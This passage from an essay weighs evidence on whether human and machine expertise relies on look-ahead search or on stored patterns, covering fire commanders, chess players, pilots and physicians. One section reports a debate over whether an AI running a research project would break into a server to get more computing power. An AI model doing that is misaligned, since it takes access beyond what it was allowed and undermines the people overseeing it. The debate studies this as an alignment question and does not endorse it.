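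Stronger networks than this one have appeared since. Later in 2024, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, from the Leela Chess Zero team, described transformers trained to play as well as possible rather than to copy another engine. It reports that one of them found a famous plan in which the English grandmaster Nigel Short walked his king up the board. In another position, the same network set out to trap a white rook, but only when a white pawn stood where it would block the rook's escape. These selected examples show that the network can find moves that most people would attribute to long-term planning, but not how often it does. Researchers have also begun to ask whether networks of this kind have learned to look ahead internally, which the absence of an explicit search doesn't rule out.

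### Whether stored computation is enough for research

A scientist's problems are much less uniform than those of chess, where the rules never change. Gillen and MacDermott discussed whether stored computation could be enough for an AI that completes a novel six-month research project in machine learning. They agreed that the AI would have to set objectives, break them into smaller ones, and revise its plans. They disagreed about how far its planning would extend, such as whether an AI that needed more computing power would think of breaking into a server to use its chips or would plan only within ordinary research.

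MacDermott thought an AI trained on human work might well stay within research, because it could learn to combine familiar tactics in new ways without ever searching everything it knows for a way to reach its goal. It could understand how to break into a server, yet might never use that knowledge in its planning. He also doubted that a system is equally consequentialist in everything it does. For example, it could choose chess moves by explicit look-ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it had heard.

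In his view, systems become more capable largely by storing more useful computation and combining it better. A chess program with excellent stored estimates of positions plays much better than one with crude estimates, even if both run the same search. It also behaves more like an agent that reliably pursues a win.

Gillen described a range of programs, from one that repeats a memorized series of actions to one that works out every action from the desired outcome. Programs in between have memorized more abstract patterns, which still work in situations less like those in which they were learned. Gillen argued that research pushes a system towards the planning end, because researchers constantly notice that they lack some knowledge, find a way to get it, and use it in their next plan. An AI that could do this well enough to discover things nobody knew would have practised it in thousands of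 different contexts. Gillen thought it would be strange if the habit then failed when the AI lacked computing power.

Gillen also thought that in any truly novel six-month project, he could find more than ten parts that differed more from the AI's training than breaking into a server would. He argued that if the AI could manage those parts, it could manage the server. MacDermott said that he had no refutation. But Gillen admitted that he had no good definition of "different", which the argument needs. Two tasks that look equally strange to a person may not be equally far from what a network has learned.

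MacDermott's best reply was that, because of how networks retrieve knowledge, a habit of looking for useful knowledge might work in one context and fail in another that seems almost identical. For example, some language models could name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, could not name her son. Gillen answered that the habit would still operate even if the knowledge were hard to retrieve.

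Later in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue with Gillen, MacDermott imagined training an AI to favour one scientist's style of research. He expected this to change which strategies the AI thought of without giving it a new goal, so it might overlook some effective methods. Gillen thought a capable researcher would eventually notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and do something about it.

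Gillen argues persuasively that stored results are least useful against completely new obstacles, where it is also hardest to know which of them no longer apply. The firefighter with the swapped corridors has this problem. But Gillen's argument doesn't show that a capable system relies less on memory, because a system can store ways of searching as well as the results of a search. One of his own examples of a general pattern is "consider places where this knowledge could be found". That is a memorized habit, and using it on a new problem starts a new search. A commander who has learned always to ask what could go wrong has stored a similar habit. So MacDermott could be right that capability consists largely of stored computation, and Gillen could be right that some of this computation produces planning in unfamiliar situations. How widely such habits apply is still disputed, and the evidence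 so far is mostly intuition.

### What would count against relocated search

The claim that the search was done earlier can easily become empty. If a commander deliberates at a fire, he is searching. If he doesn't, he must have searched earlier, and if he had no chance to, perhaps his teachers or evolution did it for him. The claim tells us something only if some possible observation would show that the search was not done earlier.

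One such observation would be reliable success without any opportunity to learn. Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition needs an environment with dependable cues and enough practice to learn them. Without that practice, they write, a correct intuition can only be luck or magic. Their example is firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding, a danger that ordinary fires don't teach anyone to recognize. A commander would refute the claim if he repeatedly did the right thing in situations that nothing in his past had prepared him for, without searching on the spot.

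It would be hard to show that this had happened. Gillen makes a similar point about AI in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, saying that one has to know an agent's history and see it overcome many different new obstacles to be sure that it isn't repeating earlier actions. Researchers can check a network's training data, as Ruoss and colleagues did when they counted repeated positions, but nobody has a comparable record of a commander's fires, conversations and daydreams.

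Mistakes are easier to study. When a situation changes, a person who relies on stored results should make mistakes by doing what used to be correct, such as going left to a pump that has since run dry. An expert who adjusted at once to changes in both outcomes and routes would not be relying on stored results alone. But this would suggest that the expert was searching quickly at that moment, and wouldn't show that they had become skilled without search.

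The claim also fails if the expert learned without search, which may be quite common. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. Some of the signs they used had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The nurses may have learned them by seeing many sick infants and finding out later what was wrong, without trying out actions to reach a goal. Kahneman and Klein compare this sort of recognition to a small child's ability to tell a dog from a cat, which the child didn't learn by means-ends search.

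Someone who thinks the search was done earlier could reply that the nurses' brains searched through possible ways of classifying infants. This widens "search" from looking for actions that lead to a wanted outcome to any learning that improves with experience. Search in this wider sense may well lie behind every skill, but that doesn't support the view that competence requires represented goals.

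## How unfamiliar were the situations?

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about novel situations, so experts are evidence against it only if they still do well without searching when their stored patterns don't apply. Researchers have rarely tested this directly, partly because it is hard to find problems that are new to an expert but still within the expert's field.

### A fire outside the local crews' experience

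The most unfamiliar incident in the fireground interviews was the oil pumping station fire, which was so large that Klein and colleagues counted it as three of their 32 incidents. On Christmas Eve, a storage tank ruptured and the oil caught fire. The flames rose more than 50 feet, the wind chill was −40°F, and the site had no hydrants and very little foam. Fire departments from six small towns had to work out on the spot how to coordinate.

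Two officers described the fire, and their accounts supplied 22 of the study's 156 decision points.

| How the officers arrived at the action | All other incidents | Pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a prototype or a remembered case | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) |
| Deliberated between options | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) |
| Constructed an option for an unfamiliar situation | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) |
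| Total | 134 | 22 |

Klein and colleagues write that the crews deliberated over roughly 59% of the pumping station decisions, but their tables list eight of 22 (36%). Either way, recognition was about half as common there as elsewhere.

That is to be expected if recognition depends on stored patterns, but unfamiliarity was not the only difference. The officers at the pumping station almost always deliberated in a group. A group has to talk about options before it can agree on one, even if every member would have recognized an answer alone. The officers also took longer, with nine of the 22 decisions taking more than five minutes, compared with none of the other 134.

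Time pressure probably doesn't explain most of the gap. On the study's four-point scale of time pressure, most of the pumping station decisions fell at the second level, where the fire might escalate but the officer perhaps had minutes to decide. At that level, officers matched 33 of 40 decisions in the other incidents and only 7 of 16 at the pumping station, a gap almost as wide as the overall one. But these data aren't enough to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of working in a group, and all 22 pumping station decisions come from a single fire.

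Even at the pumping station, the officers recognized what to do in ten cases, and parts of the fire were familiar. The captain who first took charge moved nearby residents out of their homes. When he saw oil creeping along a ditch towards a chemical plant, he had volunteers block the ditch with salt and gravel. He also remembered successfully fighting a fire around the rim of an oil tank years earlier by climbing a ladder and spraying foam on it. This time the tank was full and flames had already engulfed it once, so he and the other chiefs thought that approach was too dangerous because the tank might rupture while someone was on the ladder.

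After that, the crews had to search, with little success. They sprayed foam from a ladder truck on the highway, but the truck was too far away and the wind broke up the foam. They thought of steel pipes that would hook over the side of the tank, and machine shops made some in about two hours, but the heat seemed to destroy the foam. One commander recalled that "our heads were like stone". Specialists from an oil company then climbed the tank and failed too, partly because their truck needed fuel and then froze. Finally, two men arrived from a firm with experience of such fires. The chiefs thought these men knew at once what to do and where to get the equipment, and the men eventually put the fire out.

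The fire was a new instance of a known kind for those two men, but for the local chiefs it was close to a situation that no stored pattern fits. Besides recognition, the chiefs used deliberate search, as Rasmussen's account predicts, but it did not make up for the knowledge they lacked. They still blocked the ditch, and nobody was seriously injured.

### Noticing that something does not fit

An expert can sometimes respond well without recognizing what is happening. In another of the incidents, an officer led his men into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back, and directed water at it, but the water did not have the effect he expected. He backed off and tried again. By then the house was becoming intensely hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. He had not suspected that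 the real fire was in the basement.

The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues' explanation is that heat, noise and the effect of water went together in the fires he knew but not in this house. A fire below the floor accounts for this mismatch, because the water never reached it and the rooms above could be hot without being loud.

The officer could tell from experience that this was not an ordinary house fire, but he could not tell what it was. He pulled his men out, which is a safe response to almost any fire that a commander doesn't understand. He succeeded even though no stored pattern fitted, but only in a limited way, because he didn't need to know what was wrong to get his men out, as he would have had to find the fire to put it out.

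Noticing a mismatch is therefore a different skill from knowing what to do, and it helps mainly when there is a safe fallback. The Israeli general dealing with the Libyan airliner also saw that its behaviour didn't fit. But he had to either let the plane go or stop it, with no neutral option, and he settled on the wrong explanation.

Klein and colleagues found only three decision points where a mismatch made an officer change his plan, which is too few to show how reliable mismatches are as warnings. The interviews may also make them seem more reliable than they are, because an officer will remember leaving a house just before the floor gave way but may well forget the houses he left unnecessarily.

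Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to tell that a situation is anomalous as a mark of genuine expertise. They mention doctors who realize that a case fits no familiar category and deliberately search for a diagnosis. But they think people are much worse at judging their own intuitions. An expert may spot a fire that breaks the usual pattern and still be unable to tell whether a hunch about it comes from long experience or from a misleading resemblance, since both kinds of hunch can feel equally certain.

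### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for skilled intuition, dependable cues and enough practice to learn them, which help explain where it stops working. They say an environment has high *validity* if identifiable cues reliably predict later events or the outcomes of possible actions. A building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs. A share price that is about to rise probably doesn't, because traders would already have acted on any public sign. An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain, as in poker, where even the best player loses some hands.

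Practice teaches people the cues only if feedback is quick and clear, and feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which made his predictions come true, so he would never have noticed a mismatch however many patients he saw.

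When a situation fits no pattern an expert has stored, the expert has had no chance to learn its cues. The expert's intuition about it can then be right only by luck or because part of the situation is familiar after all.

Experts can reach this point without leaving their own profession. In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on many occupations and listed those in which experienced people performed well and those in which they performed poorly. Livestock judges and test pilots were on the first list, and stockbrokers and court judges were on the second. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule. An auditor may be good at checking how much customers owe a company but poor at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than they predict hail.

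Klein and Kahneman emphasize different kinds of unfamiliar situation. Klein thinks of people who keep doing the same task, such as putting out fires, and occasionally meet a strange case. In his experience, engineers and weather forecasters usually know where their competence ends and refer questions beyond it to someone else. Kahneman thinks of people who apply real knowledge to a task it doesn't equip them for, such as a financial analyst who understands a company well and so feels able to judge whether its shares are cheap. The analyst gets little useful feedback on that judgment and can stay confident for years.

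A commander with 23 years' experience may therefore be a novice at the one part of an incident that makes it unusual. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein name chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a genuinely new challenge. Even a position that nobody has seen before is usually of a familiar kind, so we can learn little from chess about the most unfamiliar situations.

### Working forward and working backward

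If familiarity lets experts do without means-ends search, people should search more when a problem is less familiar to them. Jill Larkin, John McDermott, Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon reviewed some of the best-known evidence in *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* (1980).

Suppose a car starts from rest, accelerates steadily at 2 m/s² and covers 100 m, and a student has to find its average speed. A novice typically begins with the unknown. Average speed is distance divided by time, the novice doesn't know the time, so finding the time becomes a subgoal. The equation for steady acceleration from rest,

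*d* = ½*at*²

gives 100 = ½ × 2 × *t*², so the time is 10 seconds and the average speed is 10 m/s. An expert uses the same equations but starts from what the problem supplies. Seeing an acceleration and a distance, the expert works out the time straight away, and then the average speed.

The novice uses means-ends analysis, much like the parent with the dead battery. In one of the studies behind this finding, Simon and Simon gave textbook problems of this kind to one expert and one novice. The expert worked forward and took about a quarter as long as the novice. Two people are a very small sample, but the contrast became one of the most cited results in research on expertise.

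The study used easy textbook problems, which were unfamiliar only to the novice. For the expert, each was a new instance of a known kind. The comparison shows that people search backward when they lack patterns and work forward when they have them. It doesn't show what physicists do with problems that are hard for them, so we can't conclude from it that experts outgrow means-ends search. It also doesn't show that the expert had no goal, because the expert was working toward the answer the problem asked for.

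In *Knowledge Based Solution Strategies in Medical Reasoning* (1986), Vimla Patel and Guy Groen had seven cardiologists read a case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the inner lining of the heart, and then explain what was going wrong in the patient's body. The explanations of the four who made the right diagnosis ran purely forward, from the findings to the disease. The other three mixed forward and backward reasoning, sometimes starting from a suspected disease and looking for findings it would explain.

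Backward reasoning probably didn't cause the mistakes, since doctors who did not recognize the disease would have had more reason to test hypotheses and also more chance of being wrong. In later work, Patel, Groen and José Arocha found that doctors turned to backward reasoning when a case contained findings that their main diagnosis left unexplained. This fits the idea that a mismatch sets off a more deliberate process. However, the doctor works back from a possible cause, whereas the novice in physics works back from a wanted result, so the medical studies are evidence about explicit hypothesis testing rather than means-ends search. The endocarditis case was also within the cardiologists' specialty, so it was a new example of a familiar kind of problem.

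In *How Experts Solve a Novel Problem in Experimental Design* (1993), Jan Maarten Schraagen gave experts a less familiar task. He asked participants to think aloud while designing an experiment on what people taste when they drink different brands of cola. The participants ranged from students to experienced experimental psychologists who had never studied taste, and he compared them with specialists who had. The task was a new combination of known parts for the experienced psychologists, who knew how to design experiments but not how to design this one.

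The experts who did not specialize in taste divided the problem into smaller ones and solved these in a particular order, as the specialists did. Where they lacked specific knowledge of taste, they used general knowledge of design. But their designs were considerably worse than those of the specialists. Schraagen concluded that the form of their reasoning stayed intact when the subject was new to them, but its content got worse.

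The psychologists had a search method stored in memory, much like the general habits Gillen described. They set subproblems and worked through them. The study does not support the idea that experts solve unfamiliar problems by simply seeing the answer.

In *Specialization Effect and Its Influence on Memory and Problem Solving in Expert Chess Players* (2009), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested players who specialized in different openings. Players solving problems from their own opening did about as well as players rated some 200 points higher (one standard deviation) who were solving problems outside their specialty. Players also followed fewer lines of play, but to a greater depth, in their own opening than outside it. The less familiar problems were still ordinary chess, somewhere between a new instance of a known kind and a new combination of known parts, so even a modest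 loss of familiarity made experts play worse and search more broadly.

### Practised emergencies that arrive unannounced

Airline pilots learn set responses to dangerous events and practise them regularly, often in predictable drills. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well pilots carry out those responses when the events are presented differently. Their study put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and is described in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

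All 18 pilots responded correctly to each emergency when it came as it does in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways. The emergencies were an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an aerodynamic stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* adds that the pilots responded more slowly when an event surprised them. Geven concluded that people have to learn to recognize an emergency in its many forms, and that ordinary drills don't teach this.

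Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, isolated surprise more carefully. They briefed 20 airline pilots on how to recover from a stall and let them practise in a simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise, and the order varied between pilots. In the expected run, the pilots knew a stall would come as they passed a landmark. In the surprise run, they believed the experiment had moved on to a part about illusions of movement. Just before the landmark, an experimenter asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttles. While they looked away from their displays, a tailwind cut their airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

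The researchers checked each recovery against four steps derived from official guidance.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met it when expecting the stall | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down promptly and enough to end the stall warning without setting it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
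| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of the criteria when surprised than when expecting the stall, and none met more. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though part of that increase must come from looking away. All the pilots recovered in both runs, and they lost only about 185 feet more altitude when surprised, so surprise hurt their technique much more than the outcome.

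The stall itself was a new instance of a known kind, and the pilots had practised recovering from stalls that day. They clearly had a stored pattern that fitted, yet many did not use it properly. Landman and colleagues attribute this to the way people interpret what they perceive within a frame, a set of connected knowledge and procedures active at the time. A pilot thinking about illusions has to drop that frame before the stall procedure comes to mind, and switching takes effort. One pilot said he had a different mental image of the task and "had to switch".

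On this explanation, an expert needs both a fitting pattern in memory and a way to retrieve it. A fire crew answering an alarm already expects a fire, so expectation as well as experience may have helped Klein's commanders recognize fires quickly.

The pilots may also have been startled. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening, whereas surprise is a mismatch with what a person expected. According to the narrative review, startle could account for some of Casner's results. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a study of simulated in-flight events, responses to a separate listening task were slower when startle was more severe. In Landman's experiment, surprise rose much more than startle, and the pilots did not report significantly more anxiety, so startle is less likely to be the main cause there.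 Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events*, suggest that uncertainty about a changing environment may burden pilots more than an actual system failure.

Landman and colleagues acknowledge another limit of the experiment, which is that only about half of the pilots met most of the individual criteria even when they expected the stall. The pilots were experienced at flying but not fully proficient at this recovery, which is another case of fractionated expertise. More thorough training might help pilots carry out the procedure even when surprised, and there is some evidence that unpredictable and varied practice helps them in unexpected situations.

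But varied practice can't cover every situation. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for anyone to write a checklist for each. They conclude that pilots need flexible problem-solving when standard procedures don't solve a problem. Like Soares's argument against complete plans, their argument doesn't show how people manage without such plans.

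### When a familiar answer hides a better one

The pilots were slow to find a pattern that would have helped. Strong chess players can have the opposite problem, when a pattern comes to mind at once and stops them from seeing anything else. In *Inflexibility of Experts: Reality or Myth?* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet asked players to find the shortest win in a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known five-move sequence and a less familiar three-move one.

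Many strong players found the familiar sequence and missed a shorter, three-move win. Players of the same strength found the shorter win when the researchers changed the position slightly so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, so it was not too hard for them. With the familiar solution present, the experts' performance fell to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, a difference of roughly 600 rating points. The effect shrank as skill increased, and the very best players were largely unaffected.

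In a related experiment published the same year, the researchers recorded where players looked. Players who had found the familiar solution said, and probably believed, that they were searching for a better one, but they kept looking back at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. This is a reason not to take experts' reports of their own thinking at face value, whether they report a search or the absence of one.

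These positions were new instances of a known kind. The stored pattern led to a win, so no mismatch prompted the players to abandon it, though the win took two more moves than necessary. A Soar agent has the same weakness, because it searches only when its rules fail to settle a choice. A commander could also miss a better plan this way, and neither he nor an interviewer would necessarily find out.

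### Experts who adapt

In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986), the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out procedures quickly and accurately, but they depend on conditions staying much the same. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can modify them or invent new ones when conditions change.

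Hatano's work on the abacus found a narrow skill. Expert abacus users can calculate by picturing the beads, and the best could remember about 15 digits after hearing them once, but they were no better than other people at remembering letters or the names of fruit. Inagaki found more flexible knowledge in young children who had raised goldfish at home. They made better predictions than other children about a frog, which they had never looked after, by reasoning from what they knew about goldfish.

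Hatano and Inagaki thought people are more likely to become adaptive experts if their work varies, if they can experiment without much pressure to produce results, and if those around them value understanding. Firefighting provides variety but not much freedom to experiment.

In *Adaptive Expertise* (2002), Susan Barnett and Barbara Koslowski tested transfer directly by giving restaurant managers and business consultants problems about running a restaurant. The problems were new to both groups, though for the managers they were new combinations of familiar parts. The consultants gave better answers despite having no experience of the restaurant business. They also reasoned more about causes, which Barnett and Koslowski attributed to the wider range of businesses the consultants had seen. The two groups may also have differed in education or in practice at answering hypothetical questions,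 which could also explain the results.

In *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment*, Okoli, Watt and colleagues (2016) interviewed 16 experienced fire commanders in Britain and Nigeria about incidents that had challenged them, and sorted 65 decision points into three groups. The officers followed standard procedure in 25% of them and adapted it in 63%. One officer would normally have used a large hose, but chose a smaller one because he had seen cracks in the walls and the extra water might have brought the building down. The remaining 12%, or eight decisions, were creative. One officer had a temporary dam dug to store water in a rural area where the hydrants had very low pressure, and another fastened a hose to a wall so that it could keep spraying after his crew withdrew.

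Okoli and colleagues write that creative decisions usually arise in situations too novel for pattern recognition, which would make them the most relevant evidence. But this is partly true by definition, because the researchers coded a decision as creative when the officer could show that he had gone beyond the rules. The examples also look more like new combinations of known parts than situations that no stored pattern fits. The officer with the dam knew that he needed a steady water supply and that a hole in the ground can hold water. One officer who dealt with an explosion on a train had never managed a train fire, but he had 30 years' experience of other fires and rescues. Another said that he perhaps had only "5 or 6 templates" in his head, and that most incidents fitted one of them.

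These studies show that experts can adapt, but not that they can do so without a model of how things work. The adaptive expert understands why a procedure works, and so can judge what will happen if conditions change. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about a driver who knows the street map. The officer who chose the smaller hose had to know what the weight or force of the water might do to a cracked wall, whether he worked it out then or had learned it long before.

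An expert could still use such knowledge by recognition if the patterns in memory are abstract enough. A consultant who has watched many kinds of business lose customers may see a failing restaurant as another example of the same problem, even if the problem is new to the restaurant's manager. On that reading, the consultants did well because the problem was more familiar to them than to people who had spent their careers in restaurants.

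## Do experts look ahead after all?

An expert who reports no search may have looked ahead too quickly to notice. Klein's interviews can't rule this out, because nobody can replay a fire with less time to think or use a computer to rate each order. Chess researchers can do both with games, and they have argued for decades about whether masters win because they recognize more or because they look further ahead.

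### Recognition and search in chess

In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978, first published in Dutch in 1946), the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked why masters find the good moves that weak players overlook. He had players think aloud while they chose a move. The world-class players chose better moves than the others and understood the position sooner, but they did not consider many more moves or calculate much deeper. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 possible continuations. De Groot thought that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

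Skilled players could also reproduce a position almost perfectly after a brief look. Chase and Simon found that this advantage largely disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, so it came from familiar groups of pieces and not from a better general memory. They proposed that the patterns a master recognizes suggest moves. In their account, the master imagines one of these moves, recognizes patterns in the resulting position, and so thinks of the next move. Recognition therefore guides search and does not replace it. Gobet and Simon later defended this view in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, a reply to the psychologist Dennis Holding, who thought that Chase and Simon had exaggerated the role of recognition and that strong players search more and deeper than weak ones.

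*Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) tested these views by repeating de Groot's experiment with 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels. Each player had up to 30 minutes to choose a move in one of de Groot's positions. In the table, a move by either side counts as one step of depth.

| Level | Positions mentioned | Average depth of search | Different first moves considered |
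|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 58 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Experts | 58 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Class A | 57 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Class B | 34 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Holding was right about depth, which rose by about 0.6 steps for every 200 rating points. But the differences in the number of positions could easily have been due to chance, and the masters concentrated on fewer first moves than the class A players, as recognition theories predict. A class A player searched the longest line, 23 steps. Gobet suspects the player could not judge the positions he was imagining, so he did not know when to stop.

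The very best players may even search less. In a study by Pertti Saariluoma that Gobet describes, masters looked at 52 positions on average, while a grandmaster and an international master averaged 23. The lower figure comes from only two players, and Gobet's own study used a single position that may have been too easy for masters. Such counts also miss anything a player thinks of too quickly to say aloud.

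Both sides agree that masters look ahead, but they disagree about whether search or recognition explains more of the difference between strong and weak players. A master who has time to think is therefore not an example of expertise without search, though masters might still play well without it.

### Less time to think

Recognition is faster than search, so a player with very little time should have to rely mainly on recognition. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, applied this reasoning to matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, faced between four and eight strong opponents at once. He had much less time for each move than in a tournament, yet he played only slightly worse. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition plays a much larger part than look-ahead at the highest level.

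But Kasparov's results varied widely. After adding four more matches, Gobet put Kasparov's median performance rating at 2682, with the middle half of the results spread over about 200 points. The matches show that Kasparov needed little time to play superbly, but he may still have looked ahead, making very good use of the time he had at each board.

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Bruce Burns (2004) looked at blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. He reasoned that if fast processes such as recognition account for much of the variation in skill, players who do well in blitz should also have high overall ratings. Blitz performance and overall ratings were highly correlated, and *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience* lists this as evidence for recognition.

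But a correlation shows only that players rank in much the same order in blitz as in slower games. If every player lost 300 points in blitz because they had less time to search, the correlation would be perfect even though search mattered a great deal to all of them. The players who search best in three minutes may also search best in three seconds.

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) therefore measured how much worse play becomes. They compared classical games between top grandmasters, at about three minutes a move, with the same players' games at a tournament in Monaco. There the players had less than 30 seconds a move, both in rapid games and in blindfold games, which they played without sight of the board. A chess program counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in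 rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games.

Chabris and Hearst thought the increase in blunders was substantial and counted against the dominance of recognition. Gobet disagreed in a reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. With less than a sixth of the time, players made 36.5% more blunders, but that was fewer than two extra blunders per 1,000 moves. He argued that the increase should have been greater if search were the key to chess skill.

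A theory that emphasizes search can also explain a modest loss when players have a sixth of the time. If a player considers three moves at each step, every extra step triples the number of positions to examine. Searching two steps fewer would cut the work to a ninth, so a player with a sixth of the time loses less than two steps of depth. As Gobet pointed out, neither side had predicted how many blunders to expect, and at the top level small errors probably decide more games than blunders do.

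Grandmasters did not reliably blunder more often in the blindfold games than in rapid games, so they can evidently keep track of a changing position in their heads, which they would need to do to look ahead. They may also have played more cautiously when they couldn't see the board.

A more direct test compares a player's first idea with their final choice. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) describes an experiment in which Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave expert players complex positions and varied how long they could deliberate. With time to think, both the experts and a less skilled group improved on the moves they had first preferred, in easy problems as well as hard ones. These were tactical problems with a clear best move, where calculation helps more than it does in most positions.

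### Estimating how far people plan

Limiting a player's time doesn't show how far they look ahead in the time they have. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated this from players' moves in a game simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can memorize the best move for each one.

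The researchers wrote a program that chooses moves somewhat as a person might. It judges a position by counting a few patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row with room to make four:

value = Σ *wᵢ* × (own patterns of type *i*) − Σ *wᵢ* × (opponent's patterns of type *i*)

The weight *wᵢ* is how much a pattern of type *i* is worth. Pieces near the centre also add value. To choose a move, the program goes through these steps:

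1. It ignores some of the patterns on the board at random, as a person with lapses of attention would.
2. It scores every legal move with the formula, plus some random error, and discards moves that score far below the best.
3. It takes the most promising move, imagines the opponent's replies, and scores those too.
4. It gives the move the value it would have after the opponent's best reply.
5. It repeats this from whichever line of play now looks best, until it stops and plays the move with the highest value.

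Suppose two moves look worth 2.3 and 1.8. The program first explores the better one and finds a reply that cuts its value to 0.3. It then explores the other move.

For each participant, the researchers looked for the settings that made the program most likely to choose that person's moves. A program that searches further can more easily match a player who avoids traps that close several moves later. They then ran the program with those settings and used the length of the best line of play it worked out as their estimate of the person's *planning depth*.

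The estimate depends on how accurate the program is, so van Opheusden and colleagues tested it. The program correctly predicted 41% of moves that they had not used to fit it, far more than chance. It predicted to some extent how long people would think, and the squares it searched resembled those that people looked at. Versions without look-ahead fitted people's choices less well. Observers who watched short sequences of moves could tell the program from people only 55% of the time.

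The researchers then studied 30 people over five sessions of practice, another 30 with time limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, and 1,000 users of a phone app over their first 100 games.

| | With practice in the laboratory | With more time per move | With practice on the phone app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Rose | No clear change | Rose |
| Planning depth | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Share of patterns overlooked | Fell | Rose | Fell |
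| Accuracy of the pattern weights | Fell slightly | No clear change | Rose |

In the laboratory, planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. The participants also played faster in later sessions, so extra thinking time does not explain the deeper planning. They gained about 90 rating points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, so attention improved their play at least as much as look-ahead did. The app users' weights improved and the laboratory group's did not, which may be because the app users began with less accurate weights.

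In the time-limit experiment, people planned further when they had more time, as they should if the measure works, but they did not play better. According to the fitted program, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit. This explanation is possible, but it comes from the same program that estimated how far they planned.

The evidence that people plan further ahead as they improve is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of moves. The program fits most people best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than the participants thought they planned and more than earlier studies had found. The gap is partly because the program often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. When the researchers made it stop sooner, the estimates fell, but depth still increased with practice.

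Van Opheusden and colleagues still give recognition a role. In a memory test, people who had practised the game were better than newcomers at reconstructing the patterns that the program uses to judge positions. The researchers suggest that practice helps people see these patterns more clearly, so they can judge more positions in the same time and look further ahead. Chase and Simon had also described recognition as an aid to search.

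In their commentary *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) welcomed the study as a contribution to an important debate and noted that the game was relatively simple. Players had only a handful of patterns to learn to recognise, whereas a chess master knows tens of thousands. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess. Their most practised laboratory players had also spent only a few hours on the game, so the study shows how people begin to improve, not how someone with 20 years' experience thinks.

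### When players stop to think

If experts can both recognize moves and search for them, they also have to decide when a search is worth the time. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, measured the benefit of searching in a position as

benefit = *U*(best move after a deep search) − *U*(best move at first glance)

*U* is a strong chess program's estimate, from a deep search, of the chance of winning after a move. The program also supplies both moves, one after looking one step ahead and the other after looking 15. If the moves are the same, the benefit is zero.

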